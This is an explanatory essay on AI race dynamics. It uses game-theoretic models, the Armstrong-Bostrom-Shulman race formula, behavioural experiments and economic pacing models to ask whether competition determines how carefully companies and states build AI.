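# Does competition decide how carefully AI is built? Race dynamics and individual safety choices

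## The claim that competition overrides good intentions

Race dynamics are the pressures on competitors to move faster and spend less on safety because their rivals are moving fast. The competitors in artificial intelligence (AI) include frontier companies, which train the most capable models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and governments, chiefly those of the United States and China. Many people in the field hold that this pressure determines how carefully AI is built, whatever the engineers, executives and officials involved would prefer. Care here means a set of costly practices. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists testing a system during development, studying its likely social effects before release, abandoning projects that fail a high bar of safety, and withholding a system until there is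 evidence that it does not endanger the public.

This belief affects the debate over whether to slow AI development. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that an American halt would give China an enormous advantage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites that reply as an example of the most common objection, which is that a halt might be good for everyone but no state has a reason to keep to it. People inside the industry have also called for a slowdown. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites a July 2026 statement on "pacing the frontier" by 1,386 employees of frontier companies.

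### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that competition decides how carefully companies build AI may mean only that competition makes them somewhat less careful. Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, argue that money and staff that go into safety could have gone into speed, which is worth more when others are racing. Each company therefore invests less in safety than it would if it were sure of finishing first. Companies could still differ widely in how careful they are. The pressure is weak if latecomers do as well as pioneers, which some of the business research they cite suggests is common. It also applies only to safety work that does not help a product compete. Competition rewards fixing a chatbot that insults customers, for example, because the insults drive customers away.

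A stronger claim is that competition determines how carefully companies build AI. On this view, a founder's values make no lasting difference, because a careful company either lowers its standards to match its competitors or loses its place to a less careful one.

The boldest version adds that no law, treaty or agreement among the rivals can change the competition itself. Only this version implies that nothing can be done, and it needs far more evidence than the mild one. People easily shift between versions when they argue. An executive who observes that rivals are fast and concludes that caution is pointless has gone from the mildest claim to something near the boldest without defending the steps between them.

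### Two games that look alike

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, can clarify what the bolder claims assume. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a table of payoffs to show how advocates of racing see the contest between two nations. The table below applies the same numbers to two companies, A and B, each choosing between taking care and cutting corners. Each cell gives A's payoff first, then B's.

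| Prisoner's dilemma | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A cuts corners** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A gets 0 by being careful and 2 by cutting corners. So A cuts corners either way. The same reasoning applies to B, so both cut corners and get 2, when both could have gotten 3 by being careful. This is the only equilibrium in the table, meaning a set of choices where no actor gains by changing only its own.

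Trust doesn't help, because even if A is certain that B will keep a promise to be careful, A's best move is to break its own promise and get a payoff of 4. Playing the game repeatedly can change this, since B can punish A in the next round, but Askell and colleagues point out that very fast AI progress would make the contest more like a single round.

Now lower one number, the reward for cutting corners while the other is careful, from 4 to 2.

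| Stag hunt | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A cuts corners** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone. In this game, company A does best by being careful if company B is careful (a payoff of 3 against 2) and by cutting corners if B cuts corners (2 against 0). Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither company gains by changing its choice alone, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 3*p* from being careful and 2 from cutting corners, so A does better by being careful when *p* is above two-thirds. An inspection or a record of kept promises can raise *p* above that threshold.

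The sizes of these numbers are invented, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into anything except their order. Still, fear of a shared disaster affects the two games very differently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race raises the risk of catastrophe so much that the payoff when both sides race should drop from 2 to 1. In the prisoner's dilemma this changes nobody's choice, because 1 is still more than 0. If the payoff fell below 0, being careful alone would be better than joining the race, and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, the same drop from 2 to 1 lowers the trust that A needs from two-thirds to one-half.

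Payoffs alone do not determine which outcome players reach in a stag hunt. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* reports simulations in which most pairings of simulated players settled on the stag, while pairs of AI agents facing the same payoffs settled on the hare under every setting. These were toy learners, so their behaviour does not show how companies would act.

Researchers disagree about which table fits AI. Roussel and colleagues report that some see a race to the bottom and others see a problem of trust. *GT-HarmBench*, a 2026 collection of test scenarios for AI models, assigns races for capability to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt, though this is its designers' classification and not a measurement. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives one reason to favour the stag hunt: many of the worst dangers of advanced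 AI may fall first on its own developers and users, which makes winning by carelessness less attractive. Askell and colleagues name five things that help rivals cooperate, and each matches a quantity in the tables: a large gain when everyone is careful (the 3), a small loss for whoever is careful alone (the 0), a small gain for whoever cheats alone (the 4), a large loss when everyone cheats (the 2), and trust (*p*).

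### How the idea developed

Much of the AI safety community knows the bolder claims through the blogger Scott Alexander. His essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) collects fourteen examples of what he called multipolar traps, in which several actors each make a sensible choice and the result is one they all like less. One example concerns rats on an island with plenty of food, who spend their spare time making art. Their numbers grow until food runs short. A group of rats then gives up art to spend more time foraging and raises more young than the artists do. After enough generations no artists remain, although none of the rats had anything against art.

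Alexander thinks sweatshops, arms races and tax competition all follow the same pattern. In this pattern, known as a race to the bottom, some competitors sacrifice something valuable for an edge and prosper, and the rest copy them or disappear. Once everyone has made the sacrifice, their relative positions are the same as before and the valuable thing is gone.

Alexander also asks why competition has not already driven the world to the bottom. He answers that spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination all hold it back, and he expects technology to weaken all of these except perhaps coordination. The need to please customers is the most important of these restraints for AI companies. In his essay, a coffee grower cannot sell bad coffee but can use a poisonous pesticide that buyers have never heard of. Buyers of AI systems are in much the same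 position because, as Askell and colleagues observe, people outside a company can hardly judge how safe its models are. Alexander's solution is a single superintelligence with human values that permanently ends the competition. This could itself encourage a race, because anyone who believes in it has a reason to want their own side to get there first.

His examples do not all have the same structure. He writes that scientists who stick with poor statistical methods would switch if everyone else did, which makes their situation a stag hunt. An employer who would undercut any rival that raised wages is in a prisoner's dilemma. Calling both situations traps hides that the scientists need only a credible signal that others will switch, while the employers need somebody to enforce a rule.

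*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects to a different assumption in the essay, that people are wholly selfish, and suggests that niceness could triumph if they were only 95 per cent selfish. In the first table above, that is not enough. If A gives 5 per cent of the weight to B's payoff, cutting corners against a careful rival is still worth 3.8 to A, while care is worth 3. A does better by taking care only when B's payoff gets more than a quarter of the weight. But the table leaves out everyone except the two companies. An AI disaster could harm millions of people, and a little concern for each of them might add up to more than the prize.

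In his article *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism for the idea. Scholars mostly used "technological determinism" as a pejorative for the view that technology shapes society by a logic of its own. Dafoe thought a version of this view was defensible, and attributed the effect to military and economic competition. States and firms try different technologies and ways of organising themselves, and some of these bring wealth or victory. Those that adopt the successful ones grow, and the rest must copy them or lose ground. Eventually the survivors resemble one another, whatever their founders intended and even if nobody is greedy or foolish.

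Dafoe argued that accounts stressing human choice and accounts stressing technological necessity can each be right, depending mainly on scale. Competition among dozens of states over a century gives selection many rounds to operate. A contest among a handful of AI companies over a few years has few rounds and few competitors to select among, so one company's peculiarities could survive long enough to matter. But executives can see what wins and copy it before selection forces them to.

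Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, turned the argument towards policy. Most analysts then divided AI's dangers into misuse, where somebody uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. In both cases, a culprit could have prevented the harm by behaving better. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added risks from structure: the number of rivals, the prize, the rules and the information that determine what actors gain or lose by each choice, as distinct from what they want. After an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than which skier set it off. Similarly, they argued, changing one actor's behaviour would in many situations leave the danger about the same.

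Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that a jumpy car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit. The case is good evidence that competition lowers care, but weaker evidence that it determines how much care developers take. Other makers of self-driving cars faced the same market, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not report that they disabled their brakes too. Some of the pressure also came from inside Uber, where a different chief executive might have relieved it.

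### What this implies about a pivotal century

Some philosophers, including Derek Parfit and Toby Ord, have held that the present era is uniquely important because people alive now will decide whether humanity survives its own technology. The bolder claims about competition threaten that view because they imply that no one is deciding the outcome, even though the stakes are enormous.

The philosopher William MacAskill's concept of contingency can be used to measure how much one company's restraint changes when it has competitors. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) divides the value of a state of affairs into its significance, which is its average value per unit of time, and its persistence, which is how long it lasts. Contingency is how much of that value depends on a particular agent's choice. In the version from MacAskill's book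 *What We Owe the Future*, it depends on how much of the time the state of affairs would have existed anyway. Suppose a company declines to release a risky kind of system that would stay in use for ten years, and a rival releases an equivalent three months later. The company's choice made a difference for three months out of 120, a contingency of 2.5 per cent.

An outcome is overdetermined if it would have come about even if any one actor had chosen differently. If the level of care in AI is overdetermined, it depends little on any one company or official, and the century can be momentous without any present person's choice mattering much. But a small share of a vast stake can still be large, and three months may matter a good deal if somebody uses them to find a flaw. An outcome can also be overdetermined for each actor and still depend on all of them together, just as a prisoner facing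 a firing squad would die if one soldier refused to shoot but live if they all refused.

### Choosing the rules

The first reply to the boldest claim is that people who compete under rules can also choose the rules. In the prisoner's dilemma, if a regulator fines anyone who cuts corners 3 points, cutting corners against a careful rival yields 1, while care yields 3. Against a careless rival, cutting corners yields minus 1, while care yields 0. Both companies therefore choose care, neither is fined, and each gets 3 instead of the 2 it got before. Even purely selfish companies would vote for this rule. So a company that cuts corners while lobbying for regulation need not be a hypocrite, because it may be making its best available choice under the current rules while trying to change them. Even a fine of 1.5 would turn the dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each company does best by choosing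 care if it trusts the other to do the same.

Drug makers show that such rules can work. They also benefit from being first to market, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure have raised the "bottom" to a level most people accept. Such rules are harder to enforce between states because no higher authority can fine them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say an agreement would need a shared definition of the problem, consensus on where to draw the lines, the technical means to monitor compliance, and the political means to punish violations. They note that rival states have managed this before, with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

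A determined believer in the boldest claim can answer that rule-makers compete too. Askell and colleagues warn that AI companies can move abroad fairly easily, so national regulation might lead countries to compete to offer the laxest rules. Alexander makes the same complaint about governments in general. The reply does not refute this, but it turns the dispute into one that history can help settle, because we can check whether people under competitive pressure have changed the terms of their competition.

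### What to ask of a case

We can test the claim that competition overrides good intentions by asking whether actors who wanted more care achieved it. If they often did while their rivals pressed on, competition does not determine the level of care, even if it greatly lowers it. Stated intentions need to be checked against what the actors did at the time, because the winner of a race benefits from saying afterwards that it had no choice.

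We can test whether competition overrides good intentions by looking at cases where someone declined to do something, and checking whether and how soon someone else did it. The delay roughly measures how much the outcome depended on the first person's choice. A quick replacement suggests that it would have happened anyway. Cases where nobody else did it are harder to interpret, because restraint may have spread or the thing may not have been worth doing.

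Where competitors did become more careful, we should also ask what changed their incentives. It might have been a law, a treaty, a frightening accident, better information about a rival, or one competitor being so far ahead that it could wait without being overtaken. The strongest version of the claim that competition overrides good intentions is wrong if people made such changes on purpose, but it still stands if the changes came only by luck or only after the race was over.

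## A race worked out on paper and played by volunteers

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt give each company only two options, and neither game has a front-runner. Real developers can be careful to different degrees, and some are ahead of others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, puts both features into a short model. A journal published the paper in 2016, and several later models of AI races extend its model. Its best-known result is a formula for how careful the front-runner will be, which depends only on the size of the lead and how much the racers mind losing to each other.

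### The rules of the model

Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, with every value from 0 to a maximum μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the chance of disaster is 0.3. The losers' precautions don't affect the danger, because their systems are never used.

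A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and its AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

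Every team has the same enmity and tries to maximize its expected payoff. The solution is an equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach it gradually, with each reducing its precautions a little in response to the others.

### The lead divided by enmity

Take two teams that know each other's capability. Call the leader's advantage in capability *L* and its safety level *S*. The follower can overtake only by being less careful than the leader by more than *L*, so the best safety level it can have and still win is just under *S* − *L*. That is also its expected payoff from overtaking. If it stays behind, the leader wins, and the follower can expect *S*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when

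*S* − *L* > *S*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *S* > *L*/*e*.

The leader's expected payoff from winning is *S*, so it wants *S* as high as possible. But if it sets *S* above *L*/*e*, the follower will overtake it. The leader therefore chooses *L*/*e*, or 1 if *L*/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and the same explanation, that at this point the follower's gain from winning no longer makes up for the extra risk.

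Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. The leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, for an expected payoff of just under 0.2. Staying behind gives it an expected payoff of 0.2 (half of 0.4), so it gains nothing by overtaking. If enmity is 0.25 instead, the leader's safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent.

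| Leader's safety | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No lead** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Lead of 0.1** | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| **Lead of 0.2** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| **Lead of 0.4** | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |

Halving enmity increases safety as much as doubling the lead does, until safety reaches its maximum. In the top row, where the two teams are exactly equal, neither takes any precautions unless they are completely indifferent to who wins.

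In the derivation, the *e* in the formula is the follower's enmity, because it comes from the follower's decision about whether to overtake. The leader's own feelings about losing don't affect the result. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, so this distinction doesn't appear in their formula. If enmities differed, a generous leader facing a bitter follower would have to be just as reckless as a bitter leader. It could become more careful only by extending its lead or by making the follower mind losing less.

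The formula also assumes that the leader uses its whole advantage for safety, because a team in this model has no other use for it. The algebra can't show whether the real American lead over China works that way, because that depends on what governments and companies do.

### More rivals, more knowledge, more skill

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk of disaster over all the capabilities that teams might be randomly assigned. They did this for three situations: no team knows any capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. The table below applies their formulas to two teams with an enmity of 1.

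| Average risk of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| **μ = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **μ = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **μ = 4** | 0% | 8% | 23% |

The risk falls as μ rises, because dropping every precaution adds only 1 point to a team's score. If capabilities range from 0 to 4, that point seldom changes who wins, so teams have little reason to skip precautions. If they range from 0 to 1, it can make up for any lack of skill. Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little about μ, since it depends mostly on the technology, but they suggest steering research towards approaches where taking risks gains little.

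In this table, the risk of disaster is higher when teams know more, which surprised the researchers. The case where teams know nothing is the easiest to work out. With *n* identical teams, each wins with probability 1/*n*. If a team reduces its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the reduction divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the reduction also adds a chance of disaster if the team would have won anyway, equal to the reduction multiplied by 1/*n*. The two effects balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). A team that knows its position has more reason to take risks. If every capability is public, the danger comes from a second-place team close behind the leader, and teams are often that close. If capabilities are private, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too.

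This result has exceptions. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 1, the formulas give an average risk of 56 per cent when capabilities are private and 42 per cent when they are public. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds a larger exception by adding luck, so that a higher score only makes winning more likely. Without luck, the model gives Armstrong and colleagues' formula for the leader. With enough luck, public knowledge becomes safer than private knowledge even between bitter rivals, because cutting corners no longer guarantees that a close follower will win. In the example the paper plots, this happens once there is enough luck that a team whose score is 0.2 higher wins about 77 per cent of the time. Luck plays a large part in research, so the warning about too much information seems fragile. Even in this model, letting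 teams learn only their own capability never makes the race safer.

They use the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 to illustrate the danger of a close, public race. American officials had underestimated the Soviet programme and not hurried their own. They tried to launch a satellite that December, failed, and succeeded early in 1958. The episode shows that news of a rival's progress can make a government hurry, but it is weak evidence that the government also became less careful.

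Extra teams usually increase the danger. With enmity and μ both at 1 and all capabilities public, the average risk rises from 67 per cent with two teams to 83 per cent with five. The exception is when capabilities are private and μ is high. Extra teams then reduce the danger very slightly, because at least one team is more likely to be strong, and strong teams don't take risks. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge would be the most useful way to reduce the number of competitors.

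### What enmity measures

In this model, the care that goes into a race depends on enmity as well as on structure, which includes the number of teams, the spread of capabilities and the available information. Enmity, as Armstrong and colleagues define it, is an attitude towards losing. Two races with the same structure can end with safety levels of 0.4 and 0.8 because the teams in the second mind losing half as much. The model therefore doesn't show that structure alone decides the level of care, although people sometimes cite it as proof of that. Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as something people can reduce by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

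Enmity depends on how the winner shares the prize as well as on the companies' attitudes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the model to study a proposal that AI companies promise in advance to donate much of any enormous profits. Such a promise shrinks the gap between winning and losing. If the companies value the donations as much as their own profits, pledging half the prize halves their effective enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety then rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The gain is smaller if they value the donations less. Bova and colleagues found that companies have the most reason to sign when the race is most dangerous. The promise would be hard to enforce, because a company that wins so large a prize might become powerful enough to break it.

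Fear of a disaster has a similar effect. Enmity is what a team loses if a rival wins safely, divided by what it loses if there is a disaster. Suppose a team values its own win at 100, a rival's safe win at 50 and a disaster at 0. Its enmity is 50/100, or 0.5. If it comes to see a disaster as far worse, say −100, its enmity falls to 50/200, or 0.25, and the leader can again double its precautions. Roussel and colleagues make this perceived harm from losing control the key variable in their model of two states.

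The model's formula includes what people want and fear, so it doesn't support the claim that competition determines the level of care regardless of what people want. It does support something close to that claim when the racers are nearly tied. With a lead of 0.02, halving enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the leader's safety only from 0.04 to 0.08, and full safety would require a follower that hardly cared who won.

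The model probably understates the danger to everyone else, because its teams weigh a disaster only by the harm to themselves. The formula would give the same safety level even if the disaster also harmed a billion bystanders. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. A hazard externality is the part of the danger from one developer's speed that falls on others and so gives that developer no reason to slow down.

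### From one choice to many

Teams in this model choose their safety level once. Other researchers have studied races in which developers choose repeatedly and can respond to each other.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled a population of developers who race in pairs over many rounds and copy whichever strategies earn the most. In each round a developer plays Safe or Unsafe. Unsafe is faster, but it raises the chance of a setback that wipes out the developer's earnings. When the final prize is close and Unsafe is 1.5 times as fast as Safe, the outcome depends on how likely a setback is for a developer who always plays Unsafe. If that chance is above 78 per cent, developers settle on Safe without any regulation. Below 33 per cent, they settle on Unsafe and on average earn more that way. Between those figures, they would all earn more by playing Safe but drift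 into playing Unsafe. Regulation improves the result only in this middle range, which widens as competitors are added. The model judges results by the developers' earnings and doesn't count anyone else's losses. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, found that Unsafe play becomes much rarer when a few developers have far more connections than the rest.

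### The experiment

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned this repeated race into an online game for paid volunteers. They recruited 471 people, and their main analysis covers 338 of them. Each volunteer played a company in a technology race against one anonymous competitor. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a Safe move, which took them 1 step forward, and an Unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps. After the fifth round and each later round, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending, so nobody knew which round would be the last.

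The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points. Each round also paid a few points, and Unsafe always paid more than Safe. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A winner in the 60 per cent group who had played Unsafe half the time would face a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. Losers always kept their small earnings.

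The kind of game depends on the maximum risk. The table shows a player's expected points, calculated with Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas, if both players stick to one kind of move for the whole race.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| **60%** | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| **90%** | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

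At 10 per cent, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. At 60 and 90 per cent the game is a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the rival's choice. A player needs to be about 68 per cent sure that the rival will play Safe before Safe is the better choice at 60 per cent, but only 3 per cent sure at 90 per cent.

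The volunteers could also change their moves from round to round, so a player who always played Safe was easy to exploit. A player who opens with one Unsafe move and then plays Safe against an always-Safe rival finishes half a step ahead. In a nine-round race at the 90 per cent maximum, that player wins the prize with only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies and found that always playing Safe was not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium was to start Safe and then copy the rival's last move.

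### What the volunteers did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They also expected that a volunteer's willingness to take risks, which they measured with a choice among six gambles, would predict Unsafe play. But volunteers in both groups played Unsafe 56 per cent of the time from the second round on, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they did so.

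The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing these early results. It played Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, which differed significantly from the other two groups in a simple comparison. But this group was recruited later, and 69 per cent of it came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. The difference was no longer statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

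These numbers count against the view that incentives alone determine behaviour. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, report that when players strongly favour whatever earns most, the experimenters' evolutionary model predicts 99 per cent Unsafe play at the lowest risk, 98 per cent at the middle one and 2 per cent at the highest. The volunteers showed no such drop between the 60 and 90 per cent risks. Fernández Domingos and Han could bring the model close to the data only by making its players respond very weakly to differences in payoff. The £2 prize may explain some of this, since few people would work out the best strategy for so little.

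After finding no support for either hypothesis, the researchers looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rival's previous move. In the fullest regressions, the coefficient for a rival's Unsafe move in the previous round was between 0.61 and 0.64 for players who had played Safe themselves in that round. This means that their odds of playing Unsafe (the chance of doing so divided by the chance of not doing so) were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. A player with an even chance of playing Unsafe after a rival's Safe move would have a chance of about 65 per cent after an Unsafe one.

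The regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance found a weaker link. Its coefficient was 0.28, which narrowly missed statistical significance. A coefficient of that size multiplies the odds by about 1.3, raising a 50 per cent chance to 57 per cent. This regression allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. Part of the larger estimate may therefore come from pairs in which both players preferred Unsafe from the start, without reacting to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the coefficients as cause and effect.

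If the link is real, it works in both directions, because a rival's Safe move is associated with more Safe play. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend transparency, monitoring and credible commitments so that competitors feel less pressure to match each other's recklessness. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information, which concerned what teams know about each other's capability rather than how carefully they work. The experiment didn't test whether transparency helps, because the volunteers always saw each other's past moves.

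The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless, the finding in the paper's title, is weaker. When Fernández Domingos and Han added position to the regression in the simplest way, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play Unsafe. In the fullest version, each step ahead cut the odds of Unsafe play by about a quarter, but only when both players had just played Safe. This result was significant only if the regression also included the player's first move. For players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated odds of Unsafe play rose with each step ahead. When Pham and colleagues sorted the volunteers into four loose types, only about 6 per cent were in the one they called "reciprocal catch-up".

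The experiment's biggest gap is that every volunteer had a rival, and no group competed for a smaller or shared prize, so it can't show whether competition made anyone less careful. At most, it shows how people behave once they are competing. To measure the effect of racing, researchers would need to compare these volunteers with others who faced the same risks and rewards without an opponent.

The danger also fell entirely on the player who took it, which should make the volunteers more careful than companies whose accidents would mostly hurt other people. But the volunteers stood to lose only a few pounds, while a company could lose its business. This experiment doesn't show which difference matters more.

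### The same rules, different players

Pham and colleagues, who include both experimenters, also had AI models play the game. Over the first five rounds, the average rate of Unsafe play ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged 33 per cent and the human volunteers 56 per cent. In races of three to five AI players, Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of competitors, although Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests it would. The AI models may not have understood the game, however. In a test by Pham and colleagues, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time.

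The human results are more useful here, because the volunteers had to pass a comprehension test before they could play. At each level of risk, Pham and colleagues found that how often individual volunteers played Unsafe varied across almost the whole range from never to always. Some of that spread came from having different rivals, and some was surely noise. Still, people with the same prize, rules and information differed widely in how careful they were, and such differences are less likely to average out in a real AI race, which has only a handful of players.

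## When racing is the only stable outcome and when it is not

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Anthropic head Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), starts from these remarks. If both men meant what they said, their companies are in something like the stag hunt, a game in which each player would slow down if it expected the other to.

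In several economists' models from 2026, whether AI companies have to race depends mostly on how dangerous the technology is and on what each company expects the others to do.

### A safety threshold that rises over time

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a later paper by Fudenberg and Koh, two companies choose how fast to develop AI at every moment, from a speed of 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A company's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or how well institutions have prepared, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster can strike at any time when the more capable company is above the threshold, and only then. It would permanently end both companies' profits. Because *g* is less than 1, a company that keeps racing eventually passes the threshold. Pacing means advancing at speed *g*.

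A company's profits grow at a rate α per unit of its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β per unit of its rival's, so two tied companies both earn more if they advance together. To keep the algebra simple, suppose the hazard (the rate at which disaster strikes) jumps to a constant λ once either company passes the threshold.

Compare racing together with pacing together, starting from a tie at the threshold. Racing adds 1 − *g* more capability per unit of time, which makes profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), but it also exposes both companies to the hazard. They both do better by racing if

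λ < (1 − *g*)(α − β).

When this holds, no agreement to pace can last. A company that breaks the agreement earns at least as much as it would if both raced, whatever its rival does, and that is more than it would earn by pacing.

A company slightly ahead of a rival that will race no matter what can avoid the hazard for a while by slowing to the speed of the threshold, but its profits then grow more slowly by (1 − *g*)α. The β term drops out because the rival's speed is the same either way. When λ is above (1 − *g*)α, the leader does better by slowing for a time, so a race in which nobody ever slows is no longer an equilibrium. When λ is between the two values, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

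The table shows the ranges for α = 2 and β = 1, the values in the paper's own example.

| Equilibria | Safety rises at half of racing speed | Safety rises at three-quarters of racing speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Racing only** | λ below 0.5 | λ below 0.25 |
| **Racing and pacing** | λ from 0.5 to 1 | λ from 0.25 to 0.5 |
| **Pacing only** | λ above 1 | λ above 0.5 |

Faster safety research favours pacing because a company gives up less growth by keeping to the threshold. With a hazard of 0.4, for example, racing is the only stable outcome in the left column, but pacing can also be stable in the right column.

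When racing is the only equilibrium, both companies earn more by racing than by pacing, so they are not in a multipolar trap. The people with reason to object are outsiders, whose losses the companies don't take into account. If the companies cared about those losses, pacing would be easier to sustain.

The middle range is a stag hunt. If safety rises at half of racing speed and the hazard is equivalent to a constant 0.9, then under the paper's formulas pacing forever is worth 0.40 per unit of current profit and racing forever is worth 0.345, so both companies would gain about 16 per cent by pacing. But a slight leader that slows down, lets its rival catch up and then finds the rival still racing gets only 0.340, which is less than it would get from racing forever. It therefore has no reason to slow down unless it expects the rival to respond.

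The prisoner's dilemma doesn't appear in this model as long as the companies can see each other's progress. In the racing-only and middle ranges, two companies that start tied at the threshold can keep pacing if and only if both prefer it to racing, because each can threaten to race forever if the other speeds up. So purely profit-seeking companies can sometimes hold back without a regulator. This result assumes that there are only two companies, that no newcomers enter, and that safety improves at a rate the companies can't affect.

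The leader also races forever if capabilities are already far above the threshold, because it would lose more than it gains by waiting for safety to catch up. An industry that was able to pace at first could therefore race until pacing no longer makes sense. Before the two companies can pace together, the leader also has to let its rival draw level, which may be the hardest part for a real company to accept.

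### Trusting a rival to stop

*Racing to Ruin* models two companies that can each permanently stop developing a technology. The danger comes from developing it further, not from using it, so if both stop, they keep their current profits and the risk ends. Fudenberg and Koh first assume that each company sees at once when the other stops, and that each knows the other is rational. Under these assumptions, neither company goes beyond the level of technology at which it would stop if its rival had already stopped at the same level. A company that stops there can count on its rival to see this and stop too. That level is at least as high as the one where a monopolist would stop, and usually higher, so competition adds danger, but only a limited amount.

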